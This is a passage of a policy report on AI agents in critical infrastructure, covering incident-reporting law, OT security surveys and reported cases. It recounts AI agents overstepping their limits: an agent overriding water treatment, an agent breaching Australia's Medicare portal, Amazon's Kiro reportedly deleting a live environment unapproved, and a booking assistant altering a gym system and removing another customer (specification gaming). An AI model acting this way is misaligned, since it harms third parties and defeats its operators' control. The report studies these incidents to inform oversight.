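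Article 73 of the AI Act deals with malfunctions directly, but it covers only high-risk systems and will not apply to those in infrastructure until December 2027. The provider has the main duty to report. A utility that only uses the system must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. An incident is reportable only if it involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disruption fixed by the next morning would probably not meet the last criterion.

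Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before changing the AI system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident. A supplier that released a new version of the agent the next morning could break this rule.

| Rule | Who reports, and when | Does it apply without an attacker? | The night at the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drinking-water rules | The utility tells the state by the end of the next business day | Yes | No report; the water stayed above 0.2 |
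| CIRCIA, as proposed; not yet in effect | The utility tells CISA within 72 hours | Unclear | Probably no report |
| NIS2 | The utility warns the national authority within 24 hours, sends details within 72 hours, and a final report a month later | Yes | Depends on whether the risk was significant |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider tells the national authority within 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure | Yes | No report unless someone was seriously harmed |

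An American utility whose agent had overridden the town's water treatment might therefore not have to report it to anyone, though a worse incident could require several reports. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The utility should prepare its own version of the table before an incident and include telephone numbers.

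A utility can also report voluntarily. CISA encourages this and can protect the information from disclosure, but its reporting form, revised in November, is poorly suited to an incident in which an AI agent exceeded its task. As Mascellino explains, the form lists four kinds of cause: malicious software, manipulation of people, hacking and insiders. The agent is closest to an insider, but ticking that box could send investigators looking for a disloyal employee.

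The utility may also need to tell residents about the incident. In September 2026, CISA, the FBI and international partners published guidance on communicating during IT and OT outages, whatever the cause. *Effective Communications Key to Handling Services Issues* (gHale, 2026) summarises the aim as clear, timely and accurate messages that don't interfere with containment or a police investigation. Even before the utility knows why the agent acted, it could tell residents how long the chlorine was low, where staff are taking samples and whether the water is safe to drink.

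### When the affected party does not know

The utility itself ran the agent that changed its equipment. In June 2026, by contrast, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

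For at least two months, the government could not check its records, close the route the agent had used or warn anyone affected. A reporting deadline for victims would not have helped, because such deadlines start only when the victim finds out. CIRCIA's 72 hours start when the operator reasonably believes an incident has happened, and the NIS2 deadlines start when the operator becomes aware of one. Neither law clearly requires an agent's owner to tell an outside organisation that the agent has broken into that organisation's systems. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports only to authorities, and only for high-risk AI.

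The October practices address part of this problem. They recommend that organisations set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents, and practice 8 covers coordinating with those parties. But the practices are voluntary, and a reporting channel helps only victims who have noticed an incident.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". He co-founded Mitiga, which sells tools and services for responding to attacks on cloud systems and could gain customers if more victims were worried. But he is right that the practices mostly address the organisation running the agent. A water utility that discovers someone else's agent in its network has no equivalent list of ten things to do.

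NIST seems to accept that the division of duties needs work. In November, it announced that its report on the May workshop identifies coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. NIST also plans to update its general incident response guide.

Contracts can fill some of the gap. NAESB's *CISA Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPG) 2.0 Excerpts* includes a goal that suppliers' contracts set a deadline for telling customers about security incidents. This would help if the agent belonged to one of the utility's suppliers, but not if it belonged to a company the utility had no contract with.

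The SANS Institute asks whether an organisation's response plan covers a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers. The utility could publish a security contact who answers at night and keep a list of what to ask for: when the agent was inside its systems, which accounts the agent used, what it read or changed, the full logs, and deletion of any copied data. Staff should then compare the utility's settings with the known good state, since the agent's owner may not know everything the agent did.

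## How far operators follow the advice, and what has gone wrong

A utility can compare its settings with a known good state only if it knows what equipment it has, and many operators don't know. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that only 13% of nearly 700 respondents to the SANS Institute's 2026 survey claimed full visibility across their IT and OT networks, which means being able to follow an attack from the first break-in to its effect on the equipment. The figure was also 13% in 2025.

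In the 2025 survey of 330 respondents, Christopher found that 20% had full visibility at level 3 of the Purdue model but only 10% at level 2, which includes the SCADA servers and control-room screens. Operators therefore have less visibility closer to the pumps, where a faulty AI could do the most harm.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders, and 68% said they could not see every device on their OT networks (Pogorelec, 2026). Some of those who said they could may be wrong, because an operator has no easy way to count the devices it can't see.

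### AI use and who is in charge

Surveys of AI use in OT differ widely in their questions. The table adds two vendor surveys to those by SANS and Palo Alto Networks. One comes from *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (Nozomi Networks, 2026), and *OT Security Responsibility Is Elevating to Executive Leadership* (Alger, 2025) describes the other.

| Survey | Who paid for it | Result | What the result leaves unclear |
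|---|---|---|---|
| SANS, November 2026 (Muncaster) | Security vendors sponsored it | 33% are deploying AI or automation to make up for staff shortages | How many use AI rather than ordinary automation |
| Palo Alto Networks, October 2026 (Pogorelec) | The vendor itself | 19% use AI in four or more operational areas | Whether the AI can send commands |
| Takepoint Research, July 2026 (Nozomi Networks) | Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, both vendors | 87.7% use, evaluate, pilot or plan AI for OT security; 7.9% have deployed it for several security functions | How many use AI to run equipment |
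| Fortinet, July 2025 (Alger) | The vendor itself | 52% make the CISO or chief security officer responsible for OT security, up from 16% in 2022 | Whether that responsibility includes AI |

The gap between 87.7% and 7.9% shows how much the wording matters, since a company that only planned to try AI would count towards the first figure. None of the AI figures separates systems that advise from systems that act, so they don't show how many plants let AI control equipment. A survey by SANS and the security company OPSWAT comes closer to this question. Its topics, listed in SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), include cloud-connected AI with "write-back access to control systems".

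No one seems to have surveyed plant operators about how they govern AI agents, for example whether each agent has its own identity or whether high-impact actions need approval.

The Fortinet figures suggest that senior executives have quickly taken on responsibility for OT security, but they may not have gained authority over the plant. In the Palo Alto survey, 74% had not integrated their IT and OT security operations. Of these, 44% cited incompatible technology and 44% cited differing priorities. A CISO in such an organisation could be responsible for the dosing model's security without being able to see its logs. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), security specialists argue that OT staff need a more central role in decisions about AI, because they understand what happens when someone interrupts a physical process.

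### What self-reported answers cannot show

Three surveys from October and November 2026 covered security incidents in the previous 12 months. SANS found that 34% of respondents had experienced an industrial cyber incident. Claroty (2026), another security vendor, surveyed 2,000 business and technology leaders, 58% of whom reported a cyberattack affecting operational environments. In the Palo Alto survey, 59% reported a "significant security breach", which might have involved only office IT. The surveys also had different kinds of respondents, so it's unclear which figure is closest to the truth.

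Comparisons over time have a similar problem. SANS's incident figure rose from 22% in 2025 to 34% in 2026, which is too large a change to put down to chance if both samples were random. But SANS had more than twice as many respondents in 2026, and they may have worked for different kinds of organisation. (The SANS survey reportedly put the increase at 1.7 times, but 34 is only about 1.5 times 22.)

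Small utilities are probably underrepresented too. A town utility with no security staff is unlikely to answer a survey for security practitioners, so the results may make the sector look better prepared than it is.

Security leaders can also be more confident than their testing justifies. Only 14% of the confident leaders in the SANS survey reported routine technical checks, such as searching industrial networks for intruders, according to Zorz.

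Government inspections are better evidence because someone other than the operator judges the result. Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a finding that more than 70% of the water systems the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of the 2018 federal law on risk assessments. If many utilities fail to meet that law's modest requirements, most probably don't follow voluntary advice on AI either. But the EPA may have chosen to inspect systems it already had concerns about, so the rate for the whole sector could be lower.

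### Why the advice goes unapplied

**Small utilities lack staff and money.** The United States has over 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems (Hinchman, 2026, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*). Hinchman, a director at GAO, told Congress that water systems face staff shortages and limited budgets. CISA's regional staff had told GAO that failure to take basic precautions, such as changing default passwords, was a significant problem.

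Many of the measures for AI need several people. A utility with one engineer can't have two approve each change to the gateway, and a plant with no night shift has nobody to approve a chlorine dose at 02:00. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a 2024 workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, found that differences in resources strongly affect how operators adopt AI and manage its risks. It recommended helping poorer operators with money, staff and training data.

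Federal help may shrink instead. Hinchman notes that the Department of Homeland Security's 2027 budget request would cut funding for infrastructure assessments and related work by about 42% from its 2026 level, and funding for CISA's work with outside organisations, including technical help for operators, by about 65%.

**Old equipment limits what operators can do.** In the Palo Alto survey, 42% of respondents said that equipment they could not patch was their biggest cyber security risk. In its November report, the OT Cyber Coalition calls for protections for such equipment and more money for poorer operators. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the advice is good but operators needed it 15 or 20 years ago. He says some old systems can't be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems.

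This is an obstacle to the measures for AI. If the water utility's AI server and dosing PLC share an old network that nobody can divide, a command gateway offers little protection, because the server may be able to bypass it and reach the PLC by another route. The utility can still keep an AI off that network. Strand's objection therefore applies more strongly to protection against attackers, who don't need the utility's permission to connect.

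**Most of the advice is voluntary.** Hinchman says that efforts to improve cyber security in the water sector rely on voluntary cooperation, while meeting the legal requirements for clean water draws on the same money. A manager who can afford only one of a new filter and a test bench for the AI will sensibly buy the filter if the regulator requires it. The EPA has also concluded that wastewater systems and some drinking water systems are not required to assess their cyber risks, and that it has limited legal power to require them to.

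The OT Cyber Coalition's 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic security, AI-based defences and resilience. The Coalition represents industry, including companies that sell OT security products, so its members could benefit if operators received more money for security. In October it also asked CISA for binding OT rules, but only for equipment that federal agencies own (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*), so the rules would not apply to a town's water utility.

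CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to demand details of any AI that suppliers build into their products, but only 20% of SANS respondents had a fully working programme for managing risks from suppliers and other outside companies. In the same survey, 58% said they would have to stop operating within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared, which makes it hard for them to threaten to leave that supplier over an AI feature.

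**AI is attractive to organisations that are short of staff.** CyberScoop reports that many power and water utilities are losing skilled workers to retirement. A third of SANS respondents are using AI or automation to cover such gaps. They may find the AI difficult to supervise, because the experienced operator who would have recognised a bad chlorine dose may be the person it replaced.

Boards may add to the pressure, but the evidence for this is thin. Lee (2026), who runs Dragos, a seller of industrial monitoring, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industry is adopting AI faster than it is improving security monitoring. The article mentions efficiency and competitive advantage as attractions but does not show that boards are forcing the pace. They might do so because they can see savings on chemicals in the annual accounts but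 cannot identify the accidents that a test bench prevented.

### The Amazon case

The clearest reported case of an AI agent disrupting a cloud service without an attacker occurred in mid-December 2025, when Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost Cost Explorer, its tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report based on four unnamed sources and summarised in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One source said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, resolve a problem "without intervention". Kiro then reportedly decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

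Amazon disputes this account. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and that the newspaper's claim of a second incident is entirely false. In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson adds that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, and that users decide which actions it can take.

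The two accounts of the December interruption are more compatible than they sound, because Amazon's statement does not deny that Kiro made the change. A misconfigured role would explain why the agent could delete the environment but not why it did. If the newspaper's sources are right, the role violated least privilege by allowing more than the task required, and no human reviewed or approved the deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

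Amazon's explanation of "user error" is also less reassuring than the company suggests, because Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown is about misconfigured AI, which is that kind of error. This incident was far smaller, though, and a water plant could keep running without the spending tool that was lost.

### The gym booking

In August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia tried to book gym classes for its user. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, cites an ABC News report that the assistant altered the booking system without approval so it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The agency treats the case as specification gaming, in which an AI achieves its stated goal in a way the user did not intend.

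The user's assistant did not ask for approval before taking an action it couldn't reverse, and the gym's system accepted a change that an ordinary customer should not have been able to make. The agency recommends human approval for agents, and suitable authentication and software testing for companies that run online services.

The agency also repeats its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice would not have prevented this incident, because booking a gym class is a low-risk task. The harm came from what the agent had access to while doing it. An office agent at the water utility could cause a similar problem if it was asked to book a maintenance visit and found it could also cancel someone else's.

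### No large outage so far

Nobody appears to have traced a national or regional infrastructure outage to an AI acting without an attacker. The Amazon case affected one service in one region, the gym is not critical infrastructure, and the Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor.

This is only weak evidence that AI in plants is safe. Few operators have documented systems that act alone, so there have been few opportunities for a large failure. Reporting is also poor. Hinchman says even the full scope of ordinary cyber incidents in the water sector is "currently unknown", because national reporting requirements are still under development. A utility that investigated a bad dose set by AI might also record it as a misconfigured account or a faulty sensor, much as Amazon recorded its interruption as user error.

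Attackers have done far more documented damage. Greig reports that recent attacks hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. Booz Allen's laboratory test suggests that AI could make such attacks much faster. A small utility that can afford only one improvement this year should probably take its controllers off the internet rather than write rules for AI agents, since it may never buy one.

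### Whether following a framework reduces harm

No study seems to have shown that operators who follow an AI framework have fewer incidents. The guidance on AI in OT is only a year old, and most of the surveys do not identify who follows it.

The closest evidence is on mandatory cyber security rules, from the 2025 SANS survey. Regulated sites had about as many incidents as other sites, but roughly 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. SANS summarises this finding as regulation driving maturity.

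This finding is based on very few cases. Of the 330 respondents, 22%, or about 73, had an incident. About 8% of those incidents, or six, posed a risk to physical safety or reliability. If incidents were spread in proportion to the 58% of respondents with at least one regulated site, a halved safety risk would mean about two cases at regulated organisations and four at the others. One different answer could have changed the result considerably. Regulated sites may also belong to larger companies with more money for security, in which case the rules themselves might explain little of the difference.

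The 2026 survey has a similar result for recovery. Among organisations that test their resilience plans at least once a year and fully include industrial systems in their disaster planning, 46% said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. But only 16% of respondents had fully included those systems, so the group contains at most about 110 people. Their answers were also predictions rather than records of actual recoveries.

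A proper study would compare utilities that follow the guidance with similar ones that do not, and would need many utilities because serious incidents are rare. The table assumes that the guidance halves the number of utilities affected each year, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Utilities affected each year without the guidance | Utilities affected each year with it | Utilities needed in each group for a one-year study |
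|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| 30% | 15% | About 120 |

Serious accidents probably belong in the first row or below it, so a one-year study of them is unrealistic. Near misses are more common, so studying them could produce an answer sooner. If a few hundred utilities recorded every command their gateways blocked and every time an automatic shut-off triggered, researchers could test whether a particular measure, such as a second engineer's approval of changes, made those events rarer. The utilities would have to count these events the same way, and those that monitored their AI more closely would at first appear to have more problems.
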